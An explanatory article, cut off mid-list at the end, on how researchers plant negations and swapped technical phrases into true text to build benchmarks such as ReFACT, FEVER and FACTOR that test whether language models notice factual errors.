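# Making subtle factual errors from true text to test whether language models notice them

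## What is a planted factual error, and why test models with one?

A planted factual error is a false statement that someone deliberately puts into a true text, knowing where it is and what is wrong with it. Researchers plant these errors to test whether language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, notice when a passage is plausible but false. This matters because people now use models to check work, such as grading other models' answers or reviewing research papers.

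*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a question about the science behind the possibility of immortality, posted on r/AskScience, a strictly moderated science forum on Reddit. A user's answer explains that whenever your cells replicate, there is a very small chance that "your DNA" gets copied incorrectly. The altered version changes only "your DNA" to "your RNA". A dividing cell duplicates and passes on its DNA, including any copying mistakes. RNA is a related molecule that cells use, among other things, to carry working copies of genetic instructions. A reader who knows little biology would probably miss the swap.

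The posted answer is the source text, the passage assumed to be true from which the makers derive the false version. The span is the stretch of characters that contains the error, here "your RNA". Wang and colleagues call the altered answer a confabulation, meaning fluent, plausible text that is factually wrong. They borrow the word from medicine, where it refers to fabricated but coherent memories or explanations. Many other authors call the same thing a "hallucination". Because the definition doesn't depend on how the text was produced, a confabulation can contain either a planted error or a natural one, which is a false statement that a model or a person made without being told to. For example, a model makes a natural error if it answers a student's question by writing that mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration.

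### True to the world, or true to a document

A statement can be wrong because it lacks factuality, which is agreement with the world, or faithfulness, which is agreement with a given document, whether or not that document is right.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference into symbols. Let R be a reference text and c a single claim in an answer. Write R ⊨ c if R gives sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c if R contradicts c. Then:

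- an answer is unfaithful if it contains at least one claim c for which R ⊭ c, i.e. a claim that R does not support;
- an answer is factually wrong if it contains at least one claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or at least one specific, checkable claim that is untrue.

The definitions of faithfulness and factuality give different results when a reply adds a true detail that isn't in the reference. Suppose the reference answer to "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" is "William Shakespeare", and a model replies "William Shakespeare, who was born in Stratford-upon-Avon". The reply is factually correct but unfaithful, because there is no evidence for the birthplace in the reference.

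The distinction grew out of work on automatic summaries, which can always be checked against a source document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) separated summaries that misstate what the article says (intrinsic hallucination) from summaries that add something the article does not support (extrinsic hallucination). They found one or the other in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries they studied. Over 90% of the additions were also false, so for those systems an unsupported addition was usually wrong in both senses. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts how, as models became more capable, "hallucination" came to include any fluent statement that is false about the world, even when there is no particular document to compare it with.

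ReFACT tests factuality in this wider sense. The model receives a question and an answer but no reference document, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. This is also true in the variant that shows it the true and altered answers side by side, because neither is labelled. Faithfulness matters earlier, when the makers build an item, because they treat a departure from the source text as a sign of falsehood. That inference fails if the source is wrong or the altered statement is also true, which is one reason Wang and colleagues had people check every item against scientific consensus.

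### What planting buys

The alternative to planting errors is to let models answer questions and collect their mistakes. These are exactly the errors one would like to catch, but someone has to find them, which is the very task under test. Researchers often use an automatic rule for this, and Valjakka and colleagues point out that the rules differ. Yin and colleagues (2024) counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped with a stored reference answer by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) required more than 0.3. An answer scoring 0.4 would therefore be a hallucination under the first rule but correct under the second. Valjakka and colleagues also collected human labels for 900 answers from three models. Two annotators independently labeled 300 of them and agreed well, with a Cohen's κ of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The automatic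 labels matched the human ones much less closely.

Errors that people make are no easier to collect. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) examined 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei had printed over four years. Only 147 of the errors made usable test cases, because the others were in figures or tables or couldn't be fixed by replacing a word. They made 1,100 test cases by swapping words in articles from a single month.

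Whoever plants an error also knows where it is, and so can check whether a model identifies the erroneous words or only suspects that something is off. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes an experiment that needed known error locations, because it tested whether human readers could locate a faulty step in a model's written reasoning when the same reasoning appeared in different formats. Natural errors were too hard to control across the formats, so the researchers planted one error in each faulty example and verified it by hand.

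Because the errors are planted in true text, the testers also have a correct version of each text. A model that calls every text false will catch every planted error, and testers can detect this only by testing it on the unaltered texts. The true version supplies the correct phrase too, so testers can ask the model to correct the error and grade its answer.

Finally, the makers of a test can choose what kinds of error to plant. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that review research papers. They planted four kinds of error in papers from eight fields: altered mathematics, false claims, faulty reasoning, and flaws in the design or analysis of experiments. This let them identify which kinds a system tends to miss. Their other experiment used unaltered papers, which have no answer key for quality, so the researchers relied on citations,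 awards and reviewers' scores, which they call noisy proxies.

All this control costs realism. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort test collections by how the errors got into them:

- Natural collections hold mistakes that models made while doing an ordinary task. They are closest to real use, but their makers have little say over which errors turn up, or how often.
- Semi-natural collections also hold genuine mistakes, but the makers arrange the conditions so that mistakes become likely. The makers of one such collection, PsiloQA, withheld the passage that a model needed to answer the question.
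- Synthetic collections hold errors that the makers produced directly, as in HADES, whose makers altered existing text.

Belikova and Rykov warn that a synthetic collection may carry traces of the procedure that produced it, and that success on it may not transfer to natural errors. Their scheme classifies collections by the origin of the errors, so ReFACT is synthetic because a model produced its errors by following instructions. Wang and colleagues distinguish their work from "synthetic generation", with some justification, since people wrote the source texts.

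### From FEVER to ReFACT

The method took shape over about seven years. In 2018 people still wrote the false statements by hand. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, employed 50 annotators to build a collection of 185,445 claims for testing automatic fact-checkers. The annotators took sentences from the introductions of Wikipedia pages, wrote short claims based on them, and then changed, or "mutated", the claims in six ways. Starting from "Barack Obama toured the UK", for example, they could:

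- rephrase it;
- negate it ("Obama has never been to the UK before");
- substitute something similar ("Barack Obama visited France");
- substitute something dissimilar (he attended a dinner in Washington);
- make it more specific (he made a state visit to London);
- make it more general (he visited a country in the EU).

Changing a true claim does not reliably make it false, a problem the method still has. In the French example, Obama did visit France. Thorne and colleagues therefore added a separate round in which annotators who had not seen the original sentence labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or undecidable from it. The researchers avoided the words "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth considering. Writing claims by hand had other drawbacks. Most annotators in the trials struggled to write a negation that did more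 than insert "not". The finished claims were about nine words long and had no surrounding text. As Iwamoto and colleagues note, FEVER also does not record which part of a claim is wrong.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used rules instead of annotators to plant errors. They wanted to train a checker, FactCC, to spot unfaithful summaries, meaning ones that contradict the news article they summarize. They had seen that summarizing programs mostly get names, numbers and pronouns wrong, so they wrote rules to imitate these errors. A program picked a sentence from an article and either swapped a name, number or pronoun for another of the same kind or negated the sentence by adding "not" to an auxiliary verb. For example, "Snow was predicted" became "Snow wasn't predicted", and a $12.6 million lien became one of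 $3.45 million.

This solved the problems of cost and missing locations, since the program could record where it had made each change. It produced about a million examples, half of them false. For the final test, Kryściński and colleagues used natural errors in real summaries. They labelled the 503 test sentences themselves because crowdworkers disagreed too much to be useful. FactCC classified 74% correctly (weighting true and false sentences equally), against 52% for a similar checker trained on FEVER. So a program could learn something about natural errors from rule-made ones. But many of the rule-made errors would be obvious to a human reader. The rules put people, places and institutions in one group, so in one example the football coach Guy Luzon became "Charlton coach Bordeaux".

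To make the errors more plausible, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write them in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*. Their method, FACTOR, gives InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows written instructions, a true sentence and the text before it, and has it produce false versions of the sentence. Each version must contain a false claim, be grammatical, and differ from the original by only a small edit. For example, one version changes the year a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu from 1985 to 1987. InstructGPT lists its edits before writing the sentence, which keeps the changes small. An entailment classifier (a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither) then discards versions that do not contradict the original, and another filter discards clumsy ones. When Muhlgay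 and colleagues checked a sample by hand, between 97% and 99% of the false versions were non-factual.

FACTOR does not ask a model to find anything, however. It measures which sentence the model is most inclined to write. For the preceding text t and each of four possible continuations c, one true and three false, one computes

log p(c | t) / |c|,

where p(c | t) is the probability that the model assigns to the continuation and |c| is its length in tokens, the word-pieces in which models process text. The model passes if the true continuation scores highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best models in the study managed 58% on Wikipedia, 68% on news and 56% on expert answers. Because the makers choose the facts, rare ones get their share of the test, whereas a method that checks only what a model volunteers will mostly meet common facts.

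Wang and colleagues also used errors written by a model, but returned to asking the model being tested about them directly. In their benchmark, ReFACT, that model must say whether an answer contains an error (judgment), mark where the error is (localization), and restore the right phrase (correction). People wrote the original answers to explain something to other people, and at 130 words or more, the texts are much longer than FEVER's claims. To create the errors, a model picks out the factual claims in an answer, then either negates a sentence (the "very small chance" of a copying mistake becomes "no chance") or swaps a key phrase, preferably a technical term that a layperson would not question. The collection has 527 negations and 474 swaps. GPT-4o did best of the nine models tested, averaging 54% across the tasks.

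The error in each item must be hard to notice, or the test measures little beyond attention to odd wording. The altered statement must also be false, and clearly so to someone who knows the field, or the test will penalize models that are right. Even "your RNA" is less clear-cut than it looks. Cells make RNA all the time, with occasional mistakes, so an overly literal reader could defend the altered sentence on its own, but it is wrong as an account of what a dividing cell copies and passes on.

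## How are the facts to be changed found in the source text?

A changed statement is reliably false only if the original was true, so the first step is choosing the source text. Wang and colleagues took theirs from r/AskScience, where readers score questions and answers by voting them up or down. They kept questions with a score of at least 4 and, for each question, only the highest-scoring answer. They also required the question and answer together to be 500 to 1,000 characters long, which left 10,282 pairs.

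### Do votes pick out true answers?

Wang and colleagues chose high-scoring answers because Hoffbauer and colleagues (2024) had found that the quality and score of contributions were strongly correlated on Reddit's history forum r/AskHistorians. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that humor and topicality can also win votes, and that some of the answers may be inaccurate or out of date.

Other research on Reddit gives more reason for caution, because a post's score depends partly on luck and on how many people see it. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), posts that received an artificial upvote were more likely to end up with a high score than posts the researchers left alone. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) defined an article's quality as the score it would get if every article in its forum had the same number of viewers. Higher-quality articles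 were generally more popular, but articles of similar quality often had very different scores.

Even this "quality" measures what voters like, which may not be what is true. Scores can also be a poor guide to what people like. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) reanalyzed data on pairs of Reddit images, most of which had hundreds or thousands of votes. The votes were less informative about which image people preferred than a poll of three people would have been.

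Two studies come closer to measuring accuracy, with different results. *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* rated discussions on three websites. Reddit received the top rating most often (33 times, against 12 and 9 for the others) but also got 7 of the 11 lowest ratings. *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit* is more favorable to voters. Comments linking to a fact-check that confirmed a claim averaged a score of about 42, against 27 for comments linking to one that rejected it. The researchers were unsure why, and the scores are for the comments, not the claims.

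None of this is direct evidence about r/AskScience, where strict moderation is probably a better reason to trust the answers than the votes are. The vote filter is also weaker than it sounds, because the minimum of 4 applies to the question and so mostly measures whether people found the question interesting. The answer only has to score higher than the other answers, and if there are no others, it is chosen automatically.

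### What happens if the source is already wrong

Suppose an r/AskScience answer contains a natural error that nobody noticed. If the makers plant their error elsewhere in it, the altered version has two errors, only one of them marked. It still meets Wang and colleagues' criteria for a valid item, because it is coherent, relevant and factually incorrect. But the original, which serves as the true answer, is also false. The instructions for the judgment task are to answer "False" if any part of the text is inaccurate, so a model that notices the natural error loses a point for correctly answering "False" about the original.

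It is worse if the makers alter the mistaken sentence itself, because negating a false sentence can make it true, which leaves the two labels swapped. The human annotators saw the original answers and could have discarded such items, but only if they noticed the natural error.

An item on Wang and colleagues' dataset page shows how slight the problem can be. The question is why there are no saltwater amphibians, and the answer begins, "There is one saltwater amphibian: the crab-eating frog". Several other amphibians, such as the European green toad, can live in brackish water, so whether this is true depends on how salty water must be to count as saltwater. The planted error, elsewhere in the text, changes "osmotic equilibrium" (a balance that stops the frog from losing water to the sea) to "osmotic disequilibrium". A model could reasonably point to the word "one" as the mistake, but it would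 get no credit.

### Two descriptions of fact extraction

Some sentences in a true answer are not worth changing. One of the sample answers in Wang and colleagues' prompts opens with "I'm not quite sure what you mean here" before explaining how COVID-19 spreads. Denying that first sentence would not produce a scientific error. Fact extraction is meant to leave out such sentences, and Wang and colleagues used Gemma-2-27B-it, a Google model trained to follow instructions, to do it.

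The September 2025 version of their paper describes this step in two ways. In the main text, the model classifies each sentence as having factual content or not, and only the factual sentences go on to the next step. But the prompt in the appendix instructs the model to "extract all facts mentioned in the following text that are not opinions or beliefs", to be as concise as possible, and to put each fact between tags. If the model finds no factual statements, it should return a tag that marks the text as a bad example.

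The descriptions differ in a few ways that matter to anyone who wants to repeat the procedure:

- **What the model returns.** A yes-or-no decision leaves the sentence as it was. A model that extracts facts concisely may reword them, and then a program can't simply search for the fact in the answer and replace it. The next prompt, for negation, requires a specific sentence from the paragraph.
- **What counts as factual.** The prompt excludes only opinions and beliefs. It gives no rule for advice, guesses or questions.
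- **When to give up.** The prompt has an explicit way to reject a text. With yes-or-no decisions, a text drops out only if the model answers "no" to every sentence.

The two descriptions refer to nearly the same procedure if the makers ran the prompt on one sentence at a time. The rejection tag would then mean "no" for that sentence, and any other output would mean "yes". But the instruction to be concise could still lead the model to drop part of the sentence.

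Under either description, a sentence counts as factual if it can be true or false, even if it is false. "The Sun orbits the Earth" would pass, so this step doesn't remove errors already in the source.

Some recent work still classifies whole sentences. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific papers, used several language models to pick out the sentences in which researchers state their own findings. The models received each sentence with the paper's full abstract and introduction, because a sentence alone may not show whether a finding is new or comes from earlier work. This produced 10,641 claims.

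### Sentences or atomic claims?

Many fact-checking systems divide text more finely. The practice goes back to FActScore, Min and colleagues' 2023 method for measuring the accuracy of long texts. FActScore splits a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and calculates the share that the evidence supports.

Splitting a sentence into smaller claims makes it easier to choose exactly which fact to change. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If someone negates this whole sentence, it is unclear whether the number, the date or the exclusion is supposed to be wrong. But the atomic version, "France has a population of 64.5 million", loses both the date and the exclusion. Keeping the sentence whole also makes checking less precise, because a checker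 that treats it as a single claim must mark all of it wrong even if only the year is wrong.

Liu and colleagues' solution is to keep the core claim separate from its conditions but attached to them. They write a fact as

((subject, relation, object), {(q₁, v₁), …, (qₘ, vₘ)}),

where each q names a kind of condition, such as time, and v is its value, such as 2026. The core claim counts as one unit and each condition as another, and the score is the number of supported units divided by the total. If only the year were wrong, the French sentence would get 2/3 instead of 0.

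They compared the resulting scores with human ratings of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. With the largest Qwen3.5 model they tried, the average error was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly lower than the 0.085 for a system that stores facts as simple triples and the 0.090 for one that keeps conditions inside full sentences. The format is attractive for planting errors mainly because it lists the conditions a claim depends on.

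### How lost context spoils an edit

Suppose a source text contains the sentence "At sea level, water boils at 100 °C." A model told to be concise might extract "Water boils at 100 °C". Negating this gives "Water does not boil at 100 °C", which is true on a mountain, so the test's makers would be labelling a defensible statement as an error. If they negate the original sentence instead, "at sea level" stays in and the result is clearly false.

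*Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) notes that many statements in climate science hold only for a particular experiment, region or period. Its system discards such statements if it has no way to record these limits, even though this means losing some correct ones.

An extracted claim can also lose its referent, the thing a word such as "it" stands for. If a passage compares ice with liquid water, an extracted claim might read "It is less dense." Changing "less" to "more" makes this false of ice but true of liquid water, and a model given only the extracted claim can't tell which is meant. A prompt in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) covers missing referents, missing dates and comparisons that have lost one side. One of its examples is that sustainable aviation fuels cut emissions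 by 80% compared with jet fuels. If "compared with jet fuels" is left out, readers can't tell what the 80% is measured against.

The usual remedy is decontextualization, which means rewording a claim so that a reader can understand it without the original document. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) distinguishes this step, which adds information, from splitting a sentence into smaller parts. *MaxIM* (2026) uses a single prompt for both. The model must break a passage into self-contained claims, replace pronouns with nouns, and leave out no factual information.

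In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the model extracts claims from a sentence in four steps. It selects what is verifiable, supplies the missing context, works out how the parts of the sentence relate to one another, and then splits the sentence into claims. It can stop early with "No verifiable claim" or "Cannot be decontextualized". ReFACT's bad-example tag resembles "No verifiable claim", but its prompt has no equivalent of "Cannot be decontextualized", which covers a sentence that states a fact but makes no sense alone.

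Fact-checkers need all this because they have to cover every claim in a text, but someone planting an error needs only one good sentence per text and can discard the doubtful ones. Decontextualized claims also read oddly when put back into a passage, because they repeat nouns where a person would write "it", and a model might spot the altered sentence by its style. So it makes sense to use atomic claims to decide what to change, but to make the change in the original sentence. Wang and colleagues' negation prompt does something close to this by giving the model the whole paragraph along with the sentence to negate.

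### A worked example

Here is a made-up answer to the question "Why do lakes freeze from the top down?", with each sentence labelled.

| Sentence | Label | Fit to corrupt? |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh water is densest at about 4 °C. | Fact | Yes |
| When a lake is colder than that, its coldest water stays at the top and freezes first. | Fact | Yes, if the whole sentence stays together |
| The ice usually keeps the water below from freezing. | Fact | Poorly |
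| This may have helped some fish survive past ice ages. | Hedge | No |
| I think it's the most elegant fact in physics. | Opinion | No |
| Never walk on ice less than 10 centimetres thick. | Instruction | No |

The sentence about 4 °C is the best candidate. It makes one definite claim and can be understood without the rest of the paragraph. Changing the temperature to, for example, 0 °C would make it clearly wrong without making it look strange.

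The next sentence shows why context matters. Changing "top" to "bottom" makes the full sentence false. But if the model had extracted only "A lake's coldest water stays at the top", the same change would produce a statement that is true of many lakes in summer, when the water is warmer than 4 °C and the coldest water sinks.

The word "usually" is the problem in the sentence about ice. *SciLens* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims, treats words like "all" and "only" strictly, because a single counterexample can refute a claim that uses them, but it judges claims with "usually" by the general trend. Changing "usually" to "always" would make the sentence false, since a shallow pond can freeze solid, but many readers would call that a quibble.

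The sentence about fish is a guess about the past, and "may" is part of its claim. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) describes words such as "may" and "suggests" as potentially "claim-defining rather than ornamental". Changing "may have" to "may not have" does not contradict the original sentence. A concise extractor might also drop "may" and return a firm claim that is not in the answer.

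The opinion is the easiest to exclude, and the ReFACT prompt explicitly rules it out. The instruction is more likely to be extracted by mistake, because it is neither an opinion nor a belief. Replacing 10 centimetres with 3 would make the instruction dangerous but not false, since a command can't be true or false. A model could still turn it into the claim that ice thinner than 10 centimetres won't safely hold a person. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns of a similar problem with examples and hypotheticals, which a system may extract as facts if it treats everything in a text as verifiable. The claim about ice would also be a poor one to corrupt, because safety guides recommend different thicknesses.

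## How is one sentence negated so that it becomes false?

More than half of ReFACT's errors are negations, sentences rewritten to deny what they said. Gemma-2-27B-it, the model that finds the factual sentences in an answer, also negates them. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the procedure has three steps:

1. The model writes a negated version of every factual sentence.
2. Each negated sentence replaces the original in its own copy of the answer.
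3. The model compares these copies and picks the most convincing one.

An answer with five factual sentences therefore gives five candidates, each with one altered sentence, and only one candidate goes to the human annotators.

Wang and colleagues give the model the whole paragraph and the sentence to negate. They instruct it to change only that sentence, and to write a negation that "shall not contradict the paragraph but be factually wrong". Taken literally, this is impossible, because the paragraph contains the original sentence. They presumably mean that the negation must not contradict the other sentences, since they also require altered answers to be free of internal contradictions that would make the error obvious.

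The model must return whichever copy is the most convincing and coherent paragraph "which is still factually incorrect". That condition matters because a botched negation can leave a sentence true, and true sentences are usually more convincing than false ones. Choosing only the most convincing paragraph would therefore tend to favor failed negations. The prompt gives the model little help in spotting them, because it describes all the paragraphs as "manipulated to be factually incorrect".

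### Which negations must be false?

Call the original sentence p and the altered one q. The makers assume that p is true, so they need a q that can't be true at the same time. Logicians have names for three ways in which two sentences can be opposed:

- Contradictories can't both be true and can't both be false. "Some cells divide" and "No cells divide" are contradictories.
- Contraries can't both be true, but they can both be false. "All planets have rings" and "No planets have rings" are contraries, and both are in fact false, since Saturn has rings and Mars doesn't.
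- Subcontraries can't both be false, but they can both be true. "Some cells divide" and "Some cells do not divide" are subcontraries, and both are true. Skin cells divide regularly, while mature red blood cells never do.

Contraries satisfy ¬(p ∧ q), subcontraries satisfy p ∨ q, and contradictories satisfy both. Only ¬(p ∧ q) matters for planting an error, because if it holds and p is true, q must be false. If we know only that p ∨ q holds, q may be true or false when p is true.

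Negating a sentence with a mechanical rule can fail to make it false. Kryściński and colleagues added "not" to an auxiliary verb, which would turn "Some planets are rocky" into "Some planets are not rocky", and both sentences are true. An entailment classifier could catch this, because it should classify the two sentences as not contradictory. Wang and colleagues describe such a filter for key-phrase swaps but not for negations, so they depend on the model and the annotators for negations.

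ReFACT gives a good example of negation. The original answer says the chance of a copying mistake in your DNA is "very small", and the altered answer says there is "no chance". These claims are contraries. They can't both be true, because a very small chance is still greater than zero, but both would be false if the chance were large.

The exact contradictory would be "not a very small chance", which covers x = 0 as well as x ≥ s. If the original is true, this is as false as "no chance". But most people would take it to mean that the chance is fairly large, which is not clearly wrong. A human cell copies about six billion letters of DNA when it divides, so the chance of at least one mistake is much higher than the tiny chance of a mistake in any particular letter. "No chance" is false whether it refers to one letter or the whole division. So a contrary can be safer than the exact contradictory,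 because it makes a definite claim that doesn't depend on where "very small" ends.

### Where the "not" goes

Whether a negation makes a sentence false often depends on its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. Each true sentence below has two altered versions, one still true and one false.

| True sentence | Altered but still true | Altered and false |
|---|---|---|
| Many plants produce flowers. | Many plants do not produce flowers. | No plants produce flowers. |
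| A virus may cause a fever. | A virus may not cause a fever. | A virus cannot cause a fever. |
| People who smoke can get lung cancer. | People who do not smoke can get lung cancer. | People who smoke cannot get lung cancer. |
| At sea level, water boils if you heat it to 100 °C. | At sea level, water does not boil if you do not heat it to 100 °C. | At sea level, water does not boil even if you heat it to 100 °C. |
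| Birds fly. | Not all birds fly. | No birds fly. |

As with "some", negating a sentence with "many" requires the negation to cover the quantifier (the word for how many) as well as the verb. Hedges are easy to negate wrongly because English is irregular. If a model simply puts "not" after the modal verb, a true sentence with "can" becomes false because "cannot" denies the possibility, but a true sentence with "may" often stays true because "may not" usually leaves the possibility open.

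In the sentence about smokers, the negation is in a subordinate clause. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) calls this local negation, as opposed to standard negation, which reverses the main claim. Local negation can still make a sentence false when the clause makes its own claim, as in "The Moon, which does not orbit the Earth, has no air." But "who smoke" only identifies which people the sentence is about, so negating it makes the sentence about different people without contradicting the original claim.

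People make a similar mistake with conditionals. So and colleagues give the example "If I study hard, I will pass the bar exam", which people often negate as "If I do not study hard, I will not pass", though both can be true. The correct negation of A ⇒ B is A ∧ ¬B, which here means that I study hard and don't pass. They left conditionals out of their benchmark, partly because negating them properly takes so much rewriting.

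The exact negation of a sentence joined by "and" means only that at least one half is false. "He passed the test and received an award" becomes "He did not pass the test or did not receive an award". Someone planting an error can instead deny just one half, which also makes the whole sentence false and makes it clearer what is wrong. If the halves are joined by "or", they have to deny both, because the original may be true thanks to only one of them.

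"Birds fly" is a generic, a general statement that tolerates exceptions. It counts as true despite penguins, so "Not all birds fly" doesn't contradict it. "Birds do not fly" is false as a general statement, but a model reading it literally could defend it by citing penguins. Scientific explanations contain many generics ("metals conduct electricity", "mammals give birth to live young"). The safest way to negate one is to deny that it holds in any case, as in "No birds fly", but the result may be too obvious to fool any model.

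Replacing a word with its antonym can also negate a sentence. So and colleagues accept only complementary antonyms such as "alive" and "dead", where one or the other must apply. They reject gradable ones such as "hot" and "cold", because something that isn't hot may be lukewarm. This rule is stricter than necessary for planting errors, because if the water is hot, "The water is cold" is false. Relational antonyms such as "parent" and "child" are unsafe, however, because the new sentence may also be true, as when "Spiders are predators" becomes "Spiders are prey".

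If the source sentence already contains a negation, removing it can make the sentence false, as when "Penguins cannot fly" becomes "Penguins can fly". *CondaQA*, a reading test from 2022, includes such edits. According to *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), CondaQA's makers took Wikipedia passages containing a negation and wrote three versions of each: a paraphrase, one that changes the negation's scope, and one without the negation.

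Even specialists can mistake compatible sentences for contradictory ones. When So and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write contradictions, their prompt gave "All people are dying" and "Some people are dying" as an example of sentences that can't both be true. But if all people are dying, then some are. Human reviewers checked the sentences that GPT-4o wrote.

### Why the neighbouring sentences get in the way

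A negated sentence may be false and still make a poor test item, because the rest of the answer reveals the error. In the made-up answer about why lakes freeze from the top down, suppose the model negates the sentence about the coldest water, so that this water sinks and freezes at the bottom. The next sentence still describes liquid water below the ice, and the question itself presupposes that lakes freeze from the top, so a reader could find the error without knowing any physics. Negating the sentence about the ice also causes a problem. If ice usually fails to keep the water below from freezing, it is hard to see how "this" could have helped fish survive past ice ages, as the following sentence suggests. The sentence that fresh water is densest at about 4 °C is easier to negate without making the error obvious, though "colder than that" in the next sentence then refers to a temperature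 of no apparent importance.

The difficulty is partly logical. If the surrounding sentences imply the original sentence, anything that contradicts the original also contradicts them. The model can therefore negate a sentence and keep the answer consistent, as the prompt requires, only when the rest of the answer doesn't imply that sentence. Sentences in an explanation support one another, so the central claims are often the hardest to negate without creating a contradiction. When the model picks the most coherent copy, it probably favors one with a negated side remark, which is also less likely to test whether anyone understands the explanation.

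So and colleagues had an easier version of this problem, because they worked with single sentences and could delete whatever contradicted the negation. One of their sentences says that measuring the observable universe is possible and then gives its diameter, about 93 billion light-years. When they changed "is possible" to "isn't possible", they also removed the clause about the diameter. ReFACT's model could also drop a clause from the sentence it is negating, but it would have to leave the diameter in place if it appeared in the next sentence.

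Letting the model revise the neighbouring sentences would make the answer more consistent, but it would also produce several false sentences instead of one. The false span would be harder to mark, and the true and false answers would differ in more than one claim.

### How well do models handle negation?

ReFACT uses a model to write its negations and then tests whether other models notice them. Research on negation suggests that both tasks are harder than they seem.

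So and colleagues tested whether models can tell a sentence's standard negation, which negates the whole sentence, from similar alternatives. Each of their 1,002 test items has a sentence from a Wikipedia summary and four options: its standard negation, a local negation, a contradiction that doesn't use negation, and a paraphrase. People wrote the standard negations because models often negated only part of a sentence. The models had to pick the standard negation, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

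Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning were wrong on 50% to 52% of the items. In 66% to 72% of their mistakes, they chose a local negation. They did worst when the local negation denied one half of a compound sentence, choosing it in 40% to 58% of those cases. Five worked examples in the prompt lowered the overall error rate to 36% to 39%, and training on 3,772 sentences with their negations lowered it to 15% to 18%. Local negations still made up more than three-quarters of the remaining mistakes.

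These models are small, and choosing a negation is different from writing one, but the result suggests where ReFACT's model might go wrong. Negating one half of a true sentence joined by "and" still makes the whole sentence false, but negating a clause such as "who smoke" can leave the main claim unchanged.

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) study the second job, judging a statement that contains a negation, in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*. They built a collection called NegHalu from three existing hallucination tests covering question answering, dialogue, summaries, scientific papers and biographies. GPT-4o added "not" once to each text so that its label changed. For example, a true claim about the football club Bayern Munich became false, and a false one about the actor Michael Sheen became true.

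Three runs of GPT-4o at different temperatures (settings for how random its output is) then checked whether each negation was logical and whether the new label was right. Seo and colleagues kept only texts that passed both checks in all three runs, and balanced the labels in most of the collection. This reduced 6,257 texts to 1,950. They read all 1,950 and revised 27 that were nonsensical or factually wrong.

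Adding "not" usually made the texts harder to judge. Performance fell in 17 of 18 comparisons across Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Llama-3-8B, for example, went from 77% to 55% correct on question answering and from 78% to 45% on dialogue.

On the parts of NegHalu taken from HaluEval (the questions, dialogues and summaries), those three models and Qwen3-4B tended to judge negated texts false even when they were true. They correctly flagged about 82% of the false negated texts but accepted only about 14% of the true ones. Before the negation, they had correctly accepted about four times as many true texts. In ReFACT, where the planted negation is always false, this tendency would raise a model's score.

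Asking the models to reason step by step did not consistently improve their scores. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B scored 51% on the negated HaluEval texts with or without written reasoning. Seo and colleagues also replaced some of the negations with less obvious ones, such as "fails to", "unlikely that" and words beginning with "un-" or "im-". The models still generally scored lower than on the original texts.

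However, the wording of a negation can matter. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy depending on whether the same negation is written as a prefix or as the word "not".

NegHalu's models are small and old by now, but newer ones also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared answers to pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They measured how often a model that had answered the ordinary question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. The rates for the eight models in the study ranged from 37% to 71%.

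The models that Yoon and colleagues examined in detail were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident in it. The researchers traced the models' internal computations and found that negation works mainly by suppressing the original answer ("Madrid") and promoting another of the same type ("Paris"). If the original answer has strong enough support, the model still gives it despite the suppression. The questions are odd, and a model might take "not" for a mistake, so the failure rate may well be lower for ordinary sentences. Still, the finding suggests that models can overlook "not", which would make them miss a planted negation, whereas NegHalu suggests that they distrust negated text, which would make them catch it for the wrong reason.

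A negation is much easier to undo than a swapped key phrase. Wang and colleagues included only key-phrase swaps in the correction task, because preliminary experiments suggested that reverting simple negations was "relatively trivial". A model that can identify the false sentence can usually repair it by deleting "not", even without any knowledge of the subject. "No chance" is a little harder to repair, since deleting "no" leaves a chance of unknown size. Identifying "your RNA" as a wrong phrase doesn't give a model the phrase that should replace it.

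## How is a technical phrase swapped for a wrong one?

The rest of ReFACT's errors are key-phrase swaps, such as "your RNA" for "your DNA". Wang and colleagues again use Gemma-2-27B-it for the writing. Once it has found the factual sentences, the procedure has these steps:

1. The model picks an important phrase from those sentences.
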